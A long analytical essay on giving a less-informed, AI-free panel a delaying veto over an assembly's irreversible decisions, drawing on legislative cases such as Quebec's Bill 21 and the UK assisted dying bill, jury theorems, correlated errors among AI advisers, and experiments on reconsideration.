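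On 27 November 2026 the Supreme Court of Canada upheld most of Quebec's Bill 21, ruling that the province had validly used the notwithstanding clause. It struck down only a rule that members of the provincial legislature must sit with their faces uncovered. According to Torys' *Notwithstanding, But Not Without Scrutiny* (2026), four of the seven judges held that courts may still declare that a law infringes rights while the clause protects it. Such a declaration is in effect advisory, because the law stays in force. The court issued none here because one of the four, Justice Martin, would have struck down the main provisions on other grounds and thought a declaration unnecessary.

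Three judges thought that no legislature could use the clause to impair rights permanently. Three others said that a legislature need only meet formal requirements, and Justice Martin left the question open. Whether a legislature can renew an override indefinitely therefore remains unsettled.

The five-year limit guarantees a second vote, usually after an election. Quebec held its first such vote in 2024 and renewed the override. The next is due in 2029, and the school board that led the court challenge hopes to win that vote, according to CityNews' *Supreme Court of Canada upholds most of Quebec's secularism law* (2026). Its chances look poor, at least under the present government. The New Indian Express' *Canada's top court largely upholds Quebec's secularism law* reports that the Parti Québécois, which won the election shortly before the ruling, has promised to extend the restrictions.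 In CityNews' *Quebec's Bill 21 lands in the Supreme Court* (2026), Lampron argues more generally that minorities cannot simply rely on elections to protect their rights, because they are minorities.

Sometimes the second vote would come after the law had already achieved its purpose. In October 2025 Alberta used the notwithstanding clause to end a strike by 51,000 teachers, and the legislature passed the law within hours, according to Castanet's *Saskatchewan's Moe backs Alberta using notwithstanding clause to end teacher strike*. The law imposed a contract that bans strikes until 31 August 2028, according to Milligan (2026), *Concerns rise for future after Alberta Teachers’ Association loses injunction bid*. The override does not expire until 2030, so the legislature will never need to vote on renewing it. The teachers asked for an injunction to suspend the law while their challenge continued,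 but a judge refused in March 2026.

A legislature may still reconsider quickly if going ahead becomes damaging. In 2022, after a strong public backlash, Ontario repealed a law it had protected with the notwithstanding clause within two weeks of passing it, so the clause's five-year expiry played no part.

An assembly with a similar power could include an override in its vote to launch the probes, and the probes would leave before the panel finished reading. The rules should therefore forbid any override vote until the assembly has received the panel's objection.

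### Impatience and merit

The defect of a power that works through impatience is that the concession objectors can win depends on how badly the other side wants to avoid waiting, which may have nothing to do with whether the objectors are right. Suppose the assembly is considering two launches under the same charter, one that must leave within eight months and one that can leave in any year. The panel's worry about suffering is equally sound for both, but the panel could bargain for almost anything on the first launch and nothing on the second. It could also win as much on the first launch with a foolish objection as with a sound one.

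This would also give the panel a reason to object to whichever proposal was most urgent. Finland's opposition parties got concessions on unrelated matters by agreeing not to defer bills, and a panel that wanted a larger budget or wider powers could do the same.

A majority's impatience is sometimes a sign that its proposal is weak. A majority that fears its supporters will change their minds during the year has reason to settle now, and that fear may reflect real doubts about the proposal. If 40 of the 180 members who voted for the probes were wavering, the majority would be wise to offer stronger protection against suffering. But a crisis, or a wish to look efficient, can make a majority just as impatient when its proposal is excellent.

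How much the objection matters depends on the decision. If the settlements would last a billion years and a delay only moved their start, a year's wait would lose about a billionth of their value. An assembly that reasoned this way would concede almost nothing to avoid the wait, so the panel could succeed only by persuading members that it was right. The delay would then give members time to reconsider and be of little use as a threat, which is what we would want. In practice, the assembly would be as impatient as its members, who have careers and limited lifespans. Many would want to see the probes leave while they were still in office, and they might give up a good clause for that.

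### Limits, reasons and fast tracks

The simplest way to limit the panel's bargaining power is to allow only one objection to each proposal, as Finland did. Without such a rule, the panel could turn a one-year delay into a permanent block by objecting repeatedly. The rule needs a test for when an amended proposal counts as new. Amendments that answer the panel's objection should not restart the process, because otherwise an assembly that strengthened the charter in response to the panel could face another year's delay.

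A cap on the total number of objections would instead limit how much pressure the panel can apply. Suppose the assembly considers 40 proposals a year and loses 5 units of value from each delay. A panel free to object to every proposal can threaten losses of 200 units a year, while one limited to two objections a year can threaten only 10. Conscientious members would save their objections for serious mistakes, but a panel that wanted leverage would save them for the most urgent proposals, and the cap would not prevent this. Giving back an objection whenever the assembly changed its decision would make matters worse, because it would reward the panel for winning through the assembly's impatience as well as through argument.

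Requiring written reasons, as Spain and the United States do, would also make it embarrassing for the panel to demand an unrelated favour. This alone is a weak safeguard, because a panel with a bad motive can usually give a respectable reason. It would be stronger if the panel could lift its objection early only when the assembly had made a change the panel requested in its written reasons. The assembly could then strengthen the charter and launch without waiting out the year, but it could not end the delay by offering the panel a bigger budget. It might still offer a deal before the panel objected, though a panel that disbanded after a single question would have less to gain from one.

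Fast tracks for emergencies deal with the cases where a delay would do the most harm and give objectors the most leverage, but the deciding body may call everything urgent. Ireland guards against this by requiring the president's agreement and by letting an urgent law expire after 90 days. Saskatchewan's premier defended Alberta's law by saying that students had to be back in class. A neutral official might have agreed that this was urgent without agreeing that the override should last five years. For a launch that cannot expire, the only safeguard would be the agreement of someone outside the assembly, who would need to judge the deadline without relying on the assembly's AI advisers.

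A shorter delay is often better than none. If the launch lost value steadily and became worthless after eight months, waiting a year would eliminate all of its value, but waiting two months would eliminate a quarter, so the official could set the delay at two months instead of waiving it. Fifty people reading without AI might not learn much more in that time, but the assembly would at least have to read their objection and vote again before the probes left.

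## What an objection from a less informed body is worth

An assembly that can easily wait out the delay has no reason to bargain with the panel, but it may have reason to consider the panel's objections. Their value depends on how often they identify real mistakes. Most may be wrong because the panel knows less than the assembly, but they could still be worth hearing if the panel tends to notice mistakes that the assembly misses.

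### What a second opinion adds and what it costs

Lawyers already defend some checks on experts by people who know less. American judges review the decisions of expert agencies, and a common argument for this is that outsiders can guard against the experts' tunnel vision. Vermeule (2011), in *Second Opinions and Institutional Design*, groups this review with second chambers and other arrangements that obtain two successive opinions before the law changes.

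Diversity of judgement is a better reason for an assembly to seek a second opinion than time to cool off, which matters little after months of deliberation. Like Hamilton's case for the veto, this reason doesn't require the second opinion to be better than the first. If two people estimate an unknown quantity, the average of their estimates will tend to be closer to the truth than a single estimate, because their random errors partly cancel. Consistent biases can also cancel if people have different ones.

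A second opinion can also make a decision more legitimate. When two bodies with different biases agree, the public has more reason to trust the result. But Vermeule points out that disagreement can have the opposite effect. If the assembly launches the probes over the panel's objection, people may trust the decision less than if nobody had asked the panel.

Vermeule weighs these benefits against the direct cost of the second opinion, the time lost in getting it, and the problem of what to do when the two opinions differ. On the last problem, he quotes Samuel Johnson's remark that a sick man whose two physicians disagree cannot lie down and die between them. When both opinions are binding, usually nothing changes unless they agree. Advisory opinions avoid this problem, so Vermeule prefers them, other things being equal. A delaying veto avoids it almost as well, because the assembly settles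 any remaining disagreement by voting again after a year.

A second opinion helps less when the first decider is more accurate, because there are fewer mistakes to find, and when both opinions tend to contain the same mistakes. It helps more when there is a lot to gain from choosing correctly, which is different from the decision being important. If two charters would produce almost equally good settlements, choosing between them does not justify a long delay, however large the settlements are.

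A panel that knows how the assembly voted may follow it, assuming that 300 well-advised people are probably right. This would be an information cascade, in which people copy earlier opinions and so add no information of their own. Vermeule mentions two remedies: hiding the first opinion from the second body, or giving the second body all the evidence behind it. Sharing the evidence would bring the AI advisers' arguments into the panel's discussions, so the panel should instead vote before it learns the assembly's result.

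This analysis assumes that both bodies have the same goals and disagree only about the facts or what would work. The panel's objection to the probes is partly about values, since most of its members deny that one being's happiness can make up for another's agony. If moral questions have correct answers, a body can be wrong about this as it can about a fact. If they don't, the panel has no moral errors to count, and the calculations below apply only to the factual part of the dispute, such as how much suffering the charter would permit.

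### How less competent voters can improve a group

Three experts are each right on 80 per cent of questions. Two other people are each right on only 30 per cent, so they would do better by tossing a coin. Even so, a group of all five that decides by majority vote can be right every time. Vermeule takes this example from a 1992 article by Krishna Ladha on free speech and correlated votes. One invented set of ten questions that produces the result looks like this:

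| Questions | Experts who are right | Others who are right | Correct votes out of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 2 | 3 |
| 3 and 4 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 2 | 3 |
| 5 to 10 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 | 3 |

On their own, the experts would get questions 1 and 2 wrong by two votes to one. The two weaker voters get both right, so the full group does too. The weaker voters are wrong on questions 5 to 10, but the experts outvote them.

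The example works because the weaker voters' errors are negatively correlated with the experts' errors, so the weaker voters tend to be right when the experts are wrong. If all five people made their mistakes independently, the three experts would reach the right answer 90 per cent of the time, and adding the other two would reduce this to 72 per cent. Kaniovski (2008) proves that when a jury's members are all alike, negative correlation makes the jury more reliable and positive correlation makes it less so. Enlarging a positively correlated jury can make it less reliable until it reaches a certain size.

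Vermeule calls the improvement a theoretical possibility, and expecting it from the panel would be optimistic. Keeping AI advice out may make the panel's errors more independent of the assembly's, but it doesn't make the panel especially likely to be right when the assembly is wrong. It is safer to start by assuming that the two bodies' errors are independent.

### A thousand proposals

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the assembly approves 1,000 proposals, of which 950 are sound and 50 unsound. The panel judges each proposal correctly 70 per cent of the time, so it objects to 70 per cent of the unsound ones and 30 per cent of the sound ones.

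| | Panel objects | Panel does not object | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound proposals | 285 | 665 | 950 |
| Unsound proposals | 35 | 15 | 50 |
| Share that are unsound | 11% | 2% | 5% |

The assembly is mistaken on 5 per cent of all proposals and on 11 per cent of those the panel objects to, so the panel is still wrong in about eight of every nine objections. Sound proposals outnumber unsound ones by 19 to 1, so even a modest rate of false alarms produces far more objections than the real mistakes do. A panel that caught all 50 mistakes but also objected to 285 sound proposals would be right in only 15 per cent of its objections.

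If the panel had an absolute veto, it would stop 285 sound proposals and 35 unsound ones. The share of proposals decided correctly would fall from 95 per cent to the panel's own accuracy of 70 per cent, because the panel's view would prevail on every proposal the assembly approves.

The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz studied this trade-off in organisations in the 1980s. Requiring everyone's approval blocks more bad proposals but also more good ones, while letting any one person approve a proposal lets more of both through. Which arrangement is better depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

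A delaying veto does less damage because the assembly can go ahead after reconsidering. Suppose the assembly then drops half of the 35 unsound proposals and only 2 per cent of the 285 sound ones. On average it avoids 17.5 mistakes and loses 5.7 good decisions, a net gain of 11.8, but it has to delay all 320 proposals. If an unsound proposal does as much harm as a sound one does good, the delays are worthwhile only if each does less than about 3.7 per cent of that harm (11.8 divided by 320).

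The result depends heavily on how well the assembly reconsiders, which is an empirical question. In this example, the assembly is 25 times as likely to drop an unsound proposal as a sound one, which may be too optimistic. If it dropped more than about 6 per cent of the sound proposals, the power would do net harm even if the delay itself did none.

A more accurate assembly also gains less from the panel's objections. If it is right on 990 proposals out of 1,000, the panel objects to seven unsound proposals and 297 sound ones. With the same rates of reconsideration, the assembly avoids 3.5 mistakes and loses 5.9 good decisions. Even before counting the harm from waiting, the delays then do more harm than good unless a mistake is at least 1.7 times as bad as a lost good decision. If the two are equally bad, the gain disappears when the assembly is right about 98.3 per cent of the time.

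For an irreversible decision, the stakes may be very unequal. The next table shows the net gain of each kind of veto over no veto, for the original 1,000 proposals. The unit is the benefit of one sound proposal.

| Harm of an unsound proposal | Absolute veto | Delaying veto, before the cost of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to the benefit of a sound one | −250 | +12 |
| 5 times as large | −110 | +82 |
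| 10 times as large | +65 | +169 |
| 20 times as large | +415 | +344 |

When a mistake does ten times as much harm as a sound proposal does good, a delaying veto is worth having even if each delay loses half of that good. An absolute veto starts to do more good than harm at a ratio of about eight, and at about 16 it does better than a delay that loses nothing. If the ratio for launches is that high, these figures support giving the panel an absolute veto over them. However, the two bodies would probably disagree about the ratio. Someone who thinks that happiness cannot make up for agony will put it much higher than someone who thinks it can.

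The panel could also reduce the harm from delay by objecting less often. Suppose a stricter voting threshold led it to object to 40 per cent of unsound proposals and only 5 per cent of sound ones. It would make 20 good objections and 47.5 bad ones, so about 30 per cent would be right. The net gain after reconsideration would fall only from 12 decisions to nine, while the number of delays would fall from 320 to 68. The veto would then be worth having as long as each delay lost less than about 13 per cent of a decision's value. A panel might not be able to cut its bad objections so sharply, but the comparison is a good reason to set the threshold well above a bare majority.

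All of this assumes that the assembly's own accuracy is fixed, but it could change if the assembly knows that a panel will review its work. Vermeule cites research on compulsory second opinions before surgery, which suggests that their main benefit may be to make the first doctor more careful. The first doctor might also become careless, expecting the second to catch any errors, or avoid unusual but correct diagnoses. In the illustration, one percentage point of accuracy is worth ten decisions, almost as many as the assembly gains from all the reconsideration. A slight change in how careful the assembly is could therefore nearly double that gain or remove most of it.

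### Asking someone new

The assembly's second vote returns the question to the people who first decided it. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) tests a procedure that brings in someone new instead. A person and an AI system judge a case separately, and their answer stands if they agree. If they disagree, a second person decides. In six existing datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and detecting faked videos, the procedure was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote of three people and needed 28 to 44 per cent fewer human judgements.

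The procedure is most likely to outperform both the AI system and the human majority when people and machines are about equally accurate and do not share too many mistakes. But the assembly and the panel differ greatly in accuracy. If a second panel, also right 70 per cent of the time and independent of the first, settled each of the 320 disagreements, it would reject about 25 unsound proposals and 86 sound ones. With equal stakes, this is much worse than letting the assembly reconsider, so bringing in someone new makes sense only if the tie-breaker is far more accurate than the panel.

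### When AI advisers share their errors

The jury theorem of the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet helps to show how much accuracy a group can lose when its members share an adviser. If each of 300 members is right 60 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. If all 300 instead adopt the conclusion of one adviser who is right 95 per cent of the time, each member is right far more often than before, but the majority is right only 95 per cent of the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* describes Condorcet's conclusions about large groups as controversial, and other theorems with different premises imply that even very large groups can be wrong.

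Consulting several AI advisers may not restore much independence. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports on nine AI models that judged the same 1,000 items. All nine were wrong on 51 of them, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts *n* judges with an average error correlation of *r* into an equivalent number of independent judges:

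*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

This gives 2.18 for the nine models. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise the figure above 2.6, so an assembly of 300 people whose errors were this correlated would be equivalent to fewer than three independent voters.

*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) finds something similar for three AI models that settled bets on real events. Their error correlations ranged from 0.53 to 0.69. Combining their answers improved accuracy by about one percentage point, compared with the nine points expected if their errors were independent. The models typically failed together because they had retrieved incomplete, ambiguous or misleading evidence. A human panel that relied on the same evidence could make the same mistakes.

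*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compares the forecasts of three older models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on 568 questions with known answers. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters in earlier research. The gap may be smaller than it looks. Each error is a forecast minus the same outcome, so a surprising event pushes the models' errors in the same direction. The human figures also come from a separate study.

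Spiro also looked for signs that people had picked up the models' biases after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and found no clear effect across 179 forecasting questions. The forecasters were unusually skilled, and the test would probably have missed a small effect. But even before ChatGPT, the forecasters' errors varied by subject in much the same way as the models' errors. Spiro suggests that the models had learned human biases from their training data. The comparison covers only five subject categories, so it is weak evidence. If Spiro is right, keeping a panel away from AI would not protect it from biases that people already had.

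Shared errors can greatly change the figures for the 1,000 proposals. The next table compares four possible panels, with the same rates of reconsideration and equal stakes. The assisted panels use AI advisers and, like the assembly, are right 95 per cent of the time.

| Panel | Objections to unsound proposals | Objections to sound proposals | Net gain in decisions | Most that each delay can cost |
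|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unassisted, independent errors | 35 | 285 | 11.8 | 3.7% |
| Unassisted, misses half of the assembly's mistakes for the same reasons | 17.5 | 285 | 3.1 | 1.0% |
| Assisted, independent errors | 47.5 | 47.5 | 22.8 | 24% |
| Assisted, repeats 45 of the assembly's 50 mistakes | 5 | 5 | 2.4 | 24% |

An assisted panel with independent errors would be the best of the four, but if it used the same advisers as the assembly, it would probably be more like the panel in the last row. That panel would raise only ten objections, half of them right, and miss 45 mistakes. The unassisted panel in the first row catches seven times as many mistakes but causes 310 more delays. Those delays are worthwhile only if each loses less than about 3 per cent of a decision's value. The case for keeping AI out therefore depends on independent errors, and on either delays doing little harm or mistakes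 doing a lot. The case would be stronger on subjects where the advisers had steered the assembly, because the assembly would be wrong there more than 5 per cent of the time.

If the unassisted panel misses half of the assembly's mistakes for the same reasons that the assembly made them, an objection raises the chance of error only from 5 per cent to 5.8 per cent. If the panel objected to unsound proposals no more often than to sound ones, its objections would carry no information.

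The assembly could get some warning of shared errors by tracking how often its advisers disagree. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculate how often independent advisers should split, meaning that at least two take each side. Twenty advisers who are each right 90 per cent of the time will split on 61 per cent of questions, though their majority is almost always right. If the assembly's advisers split much less often, the questions may be easy, or the advisers may be making the same mistakes. Disagreement between good judges is normal, so the panel's objection is also no sign that either body has malfunctioned.

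### How much weight each body deserves

When people of different ability share a goal and must choose between two options, the best rule is to give the more accurate ones more weight. Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, worked out how much. A voter who is right with probability *p* should have a weight of

ln (*p* / (1 − *p*))

Each voter's weight is the natural logarithm of the odds that the voter is right. Someone who is right half the time gets a weight of zero, and someone who is usually wrong gets a negative weight, so their vote counts against the side they recommend. The group adds up the weights on each side and chooses the side with the larger total.

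The assembly is right 95 per cent of the time, so its weight is ln 19, or 2.94. The panel is right 70 per cent of the time, so its weight is ln (7/3), or 0.85. If the assembly wants to launch and the panel objects, the assembly's weight is greater by 2.10. That corresponds to odds of about eight to one that the assembly is right, or the same 11 per cent chance of error as before. Four independent panels would all have to object to outweigh the assembly, or six if the assembly were right 99 per cent of the time.

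When the stakes are equal, then, a single panel should never decide the outcome. Its objection can help only through what the assembly does when it reconsiders, and a delaying veto gives the assembly a chance to do so.

Unequal stakes can reverse this. Suppose a single vote is final. If the harm from an unsound launch would be less than about eight times the benefit of a sound one, the assembly should launch whatever the panel thinks. Between eight and 44 times, it should launch only if the panel agrees. Above 44 times, it should not launch even with the panel's support, because a 2 per cent chance of error is still too high.

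*Consistency of weighted majority votes* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2013) states that the rule assumes the voters' errors are independent, each option is equally likely to be correct before anyone votes, and the group knows how accurate each voter is. Of the first two assumptions, Berend and Kontorovich consider only independence truly restrictive, since past data can show how often each option is correct. If the panel misses half of the assembly's mistakes for the same reasons, the weight of its objection falls from 0.85 to 0.15.

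The accuracy of the assembly and the panel is harder to know than that of most voters. Berend and Kontorovich estimate a voter's accuracy from the share of past questions the voter got right. When there are few of these, they suggest a cruder weight, the estimated accuracy minus one half. That would give the assembly 0.45 and the panel 0.20, which narrows the gap between them. But even the cruder weight requires past questions with known answers. Both bodies could build a record on forecasts and technical claims, but we might learn little from it about their accuracy on whether happiness can compensate for suffering.

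### Waiting before an irreversible step

Delay has a further value when a decision cannot be undone. The OECD defines quasi-option value as the value of information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. Waiting has this value only if the outcome is uncertain and there is a chance of learning more. The idea comes from Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and from work by Claude Henry in the same year. In a typical case, a developer who preserves a wilderness now can still build on it later, but cannot restore it after building. Someone who expects to learn more about the wilderness's value should therefore be slower to build than someone who doesn't.

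In the probe case, suppose that a sound launch is worth 100, an unsound one is worth −500, and the panel's objection has raised the chance that the launch is unsound to 11 per cent. Launching now has an expected value of about 34, so the assembly would launch if it had to make a final decision. If it knew that a year's study would reveal for certain whether the launch was sound, it could wait and launch only if it was. Waiting would then have an expected value of 89 before subtracting any loss from the delay, so it would be worthwhile if that loss was less than 55.

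The assembly will probably learn less than that in a year. If it drops an unsound launch half the time and a sound one 2 per cent of the time, as in the earlier calculation, the expected value of waiting is 60, before subtracting any loss from the delay. That is still 26 more than launching immediately. If the assembly learns nothing, the delay is a pure loss. *Information and the concept of option value* proves that, when the choice is between full development and none, option value can never exceed the value of the information in the decision as a whole.

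Suppose instead that the assembly could easily recall the probes. It could launch now, study the charter for a year, and call them back if it found a serious fault. Launching early would then risk only a year's harm, so the assembly would have much less reason to wait. A rule that let the panel delay only irreversible decisions would therefore keep much of the benefit and avoid most of the 320 delays.

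The same reasoning applies outside environmental policy. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, relates it to Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's research on firms deciding whether to make an irreversible investment now or wait until they know more about the returns. In both fields, a project that looks profitable today can still be worth postponing.

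Refusing to act can also be irreversible, for example when the only good launch date passes during the year. In that case the argument for waiting does not automatically support caution, and the assembly has to compare what it would lose by acting with what it would lose by waiting.

An assembly could also delay every decision without using a panel. In the 1,000-proposal illustration, it would then avoid 25 mistakes and lose 19 good decisions, a net gain of six for 1,000 delays. With the panel, it gains nearly twice as much from about a third as many delays, because the proposals the panel objects to are more likely to be unsound. The comparison may understate the panel's value, since it assumes that the assembly would reconsider just as well without an objection to consider.

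## Whether a forced second look changes decisions

The illustration with 1,000 proposals assumed that the assembly would drop half of the unsound proposals it reconsidered and only 2 per cent of the sound ones. There is little evidence about the real rates, but British MPs recently voted twice on almost the same text, with a long delay in between, and reversed their decision the second time.

### A majority that disappeared

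The Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill would have let adults in England and Wales who were expected to die within six months ask for help to end their lives. Two doctors and an expert panel would have had to approve each request. Kim Leadbeater, a Labour backbencher, introduced the bill in October 2024, and the Commons passed it by 314 to 291 in June 2025. Peers then tabled more than 1,200 amendments, and the bill ran out of time in the Lords in April 2026. Another Labour MP, Lauren Edwards, brought it back that June. Her version differed only by three minor amendments that the Lords had agreed, according to Humanists UK's *Lauren Edwards MP's Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill published* (2026). On 11 September MPs rejected it by 286 to 270.

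The Commons had not reversed its decision on any of the eleven government bills that came back for a second session under the Parliament Acts. This time the government was neutral and MPs had a free vote, so no party required its MPs to repeat the first decision.

The next table uses the party totals that Nugent (2026), in *UK End of Life Bill falls*, gives for the three main Commons votes.

| | November 2024 | June 2025 | September 2026 |
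|---|---|---|---|
| All MPs for | 330 | 314 | 270 |
| All MPs against | 275 | 291 | 286 |
| Labour for | 234 | 224 | 191 |
| Labour against | 147 | 160 | 155 |
| Labour not voting | About 20 | About 20 | More than 50 |

Between the last two votes, support for the bill dropped by 44 MPs and opposition by five. Beyond the Vote's *Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill* (2025) records 43 MPs as not voting in the earlier vote, and Ayes and Noes' *Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill* (2026) records 92 in the later one. The bill therefore fell mainly because supporters stayed away. Nugent, who favours assisted dying, draws the same conclusion.

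Thirty-seven Labour MPs who voted for the assisted dying bill in June 2025 did not vote for it again, according to *Assisted dying's journey through Parliament comes to a halt* (Mullock, 2026). If 17 of them had, the bill would have passed. Mullock doesn't say how many were absent and how many voted against it. At least one, Janet Daby, openly changed sides. She told the Commons that she had had nightmares about death after supporting the first bill and could not in good conscience vote for it again (Christian Today, *MPs vote against assisted suicide in 'victory for hope, compassion and life'*).

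An absence is harder to interpret. A member who stays away may have developed doubts, may want to avoid a row with constituents, or may have had another commitment that Friday. By-elections can't explain much, because most of the missing votes belonged to people who were already MPs in 2025. The Greens, who had gained an MP, cast all five of their votes for the bill.

### The new prime minister

Keir Starmer, who was prime minister when the Commons passed the first bill, personally sympathised with the reform. Andy Burnham, who replaced him in July 2026, accepted the principle but wanted to improve palliative and social care first. He announced he would not vote, to avoid "unduly influenc[ing] the debate". Mullock suggests that his stance may have influenced some Labour MPs anyway. That seems likely, since backbenchers have reasons to stay on good terms with a new leader, and they could easily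 follow his example by abstaining.

But support had probably fallen before Burnham took office. In an April 2026 poll published by Right To Life UK, which opposes abortion and assisted dying, 41 per cent of the MPs surveyed were certain to vote for the bill again and 45 per cent said they would still vote against it. In September, 42 per cent of all MPs voted for it and 44 per cent against. The match could be a coincidence, and some of the MPs who were unsure in April might have backed the bill again under Starmer, but it is still hard to attribute the whole defeat to Burnham.

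The decline also began before the Lords had the bill. The majority in favour fell from 55 to 23 in the seven months between the first two Commons votes, and over the next 15 months it became a majority of 16 against. So the bill lost support at least as fast while MPs were examining it as it did during the delay. University of Liverpool's *56 MPs switched their vote between rounds* (2025) covers the earlier period, when 14 MPs moved from yes to no, 15 from yes to abstaining, and only one from no to yes. Close attention to the details seems to have reduced support for the bill from the start, as one might expect of a proposal that was easier to support in principle than in a particular form.

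### Scrutiny or obstruction

The Lords never voted the bill down. Its supporters say a minority of peers used amendments to stop the House from reaching a decision. According to the campaign group Dignity in Dying, a small number of peers tabled most of the 1,200 amendments, and 200 members of the Lords wrote to MPs to criticise the tactic.

Opponents say the peers were doing their job. LBC quotes George Fielding, who spoke for a coalition that included disabled people's groups, as saying that so many amendments were needed because there is "no bigger social reform". Opposition in the Lords was also broader than a handful of members. Right To Life UK's *assisted suicide Bill's Second Reading, House of Lords, day 2* reports that 104 of the 155 peers who took a side in the opening debate spoke against the bill. But peers who speak in a debate are not a random sample of the House, and if the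 opponents had a majority, they could have rejected the bill openly.

Both accounts are probably partly right. The bill left a lot to later regulations, including much of how the service would work alongside the National Health Service, and the Royal College of Psychiatrists saw too many unanswered questions about people with mental illness. Those are good reasons for a long examination. But only three minor amendments survived into the new bill, which is very little improvement for so much time.

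The rules for overriding the Lords then made the bill harder to improve. To keep an override possible, Edwards had to bring back almost the same text, and Nugent thinks this may have helped to defeat it. MPs had spent a year hearing what was wrong with the bill, but the version they had to vote on fixed almost none of it. By rejecting it, they also ended the chance of an override, so any new bill must start again, as Nation.Cymru's *MPs reject attempt to legalise assisted dying in England and Wales* explains.

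MPs got a second vote partly by luck. Backbenchers enter a ballot for time to debate their bills, and the Institute for Government notes that Edwards came second. If no supporter had been drawn near the top, the peers' delay would have amounted to a refusal. This strengthens the case for guaranteeing the assembly a second vote. It also strengthens the case for requiring the panel to vote before it can delay anything, since no majority in the Lords ever had to take responsibility for the delay.

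Whether MPs were right to change the result is a separate question. People who think the first bill was unsafe will say the delay prevented a serious mistake, while people who think the present law is cruel will say it denied dying people a choice they should have had. The result was close enough that small things could have changed it. Ashley Dalton, an MP with incurable cancer, gave a powerful speech against the bill, and Nugent wonders whether a terminally ill MP who supported it could have swung the vote.

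### A law that survived its year

A similar wait in Sweden had the opposite result. In 2007 the centre-right government proposed letting the National Defence Radio Establishment, the country's signals intelligence agency, search communications that crossed the border by cable. Opposition members used the twelve-month delay available for bills that limit certain rights, which held the bill until June 2008.

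The year's delay changed little. The same members, elected in 2006, considered essentially the same bill under the same government. Most of the public argument came in the last few weeks, when bloggers, journalists and some members of the governing parties' youth wings campaigned against the bill. The government sent it back to committee on 17 June and promised further privacy protections because some of its own members might rebel. The Riksdag passed the bill the next day by 143 to 138, with one member of the governing parties voting against it and one abstaining.

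The larger concessions came after the second vote. Protests continued through the summer, and in September the governing parties agreed to require a special court's permission before the agency could begin an interception, and to restrict who could request interceptions. The Riksdag adopted these changes in 2009. The delay may have helped indirectly, by giving critics a fixed date to campaign around. But the government made concessions within weeks when its majority was in danger.

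The law still had faults after two votes, a year's wait and a round of amendments. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights ruled by 15 votes to 2 that Sweden's system violated the right to privacy. Among other things, the court objected that the agency didn't have to consider people's privacy when it passed material to foreign partners.

Party discipline is the most obvious difference between the two cases. Swedish members of the governing parties were under heavy pressure to support the bill, while British MPs could change their minds or stay away with little penalty. A forced second vote on the probes would be much more useful if members could vote freely.

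### Asking the same person twice

Parliamentary cases can't separate the effect of time from everything else that happens in a year. Experiments can, though on much smaller questions.

Vul and Pashler (2008), in *Measuring the Crowd Within*, asked 428 people eight questions with numerical answers, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States. They then asked for an unexpected second guess, immediately for some people and three weeks later for others. The average of a person's two guesses was closer to the truth than either guess alone. Averaging reduced the error by about 6.5 per cent when the second guess was immediate and by about 16 per cent after three weeks. The delay probably helped because people had forgotten some of what led them to their first answer.

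The improvement came from averaging the two guesses, as the second guesses were no better than the first. Suppose the true figure is 30, and someone guesses 45 and later 20. The average, 32.5, is off by only 2.5, but replacing the first guess with the second would leave an error of ten. A legislature's second vote replaces the first, so it doesn't gain from averaging, and a decision to launch can't be averaged with a decision not to. Members could still average numerical estimates, such as how many minds the charter would allow to suffer, and look at the results before voting.

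Asking another person helped far more than asking the same person again. Vul and Pashler calculated that an immediate second guess was worth about a tenth as much as another person's guess, and a guess three weeks later about a third as much. *The wisdom of the inner crowd in three large natural experiments* (van Dolder and van den Assem, 2018) found the same pattern in 1.2 million guesses from competitions at a Dutch casino chain. Waiting between guesses helped, but averaging many guesses from one person was barely better than averaging two guesses from different people.

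Telling people how to think again might help. Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, asked 101 people to estimate the dates of historical events. Half then had to assume that their first estimate was wrong, think of reasons why, and make a new estimate on that basis. The others simply estimated again. Averaging the two estimates improved accuracy by about 4 per cent in the first group and hardly at all in the second. Averaging one person's estimate with another's improved accuracy by about 7 per cent.

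White and Antonakis (2013) dispute this. Many people in the second group gave the same answer twice, so they couldn't improve on those questions. When White and Antonakis reanalysed the data with measures that didn't depend on how often this happened, both groups improved equally. Herzog and Hertwig replied that the instructions are partly meant to get people to give a different answer. That seems fair, and it suggests that the panel's objection could stop members from simply repeating themselves, though it may not make them reason better.

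### Cooling off

The traditional case for delay is that it lets people calm down. Economists test this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Many people reject low offers out of resentment, although accepting would leave them richer.

Grimm and Mengel (2011), in *Let me sleep on it*, made some players wait about ten minutes before answering. Players who answered immediately accepted fewer than 20 per cent of low offers, while those who waited accepted 60 to 80 per cent.

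Other experiments have not consistently reproduced this result. Bosman, Sonnemans and Zeelenberg (2001) had players wait an hour and found no significant change in rejections. In *Cooling Off in Negotiations* (2015), Oechssler, Roider and Schmitz tested a 24-hour wait in a large internet experiment. The wait reduced rejections when players were dividing tickets for a lottery with large prizes, but not when they were dividing small amounts of cash. A pause may therefore do more when people have a lot to gain by putting resentment aside, but the evidence is too mixed to say how long it should be.

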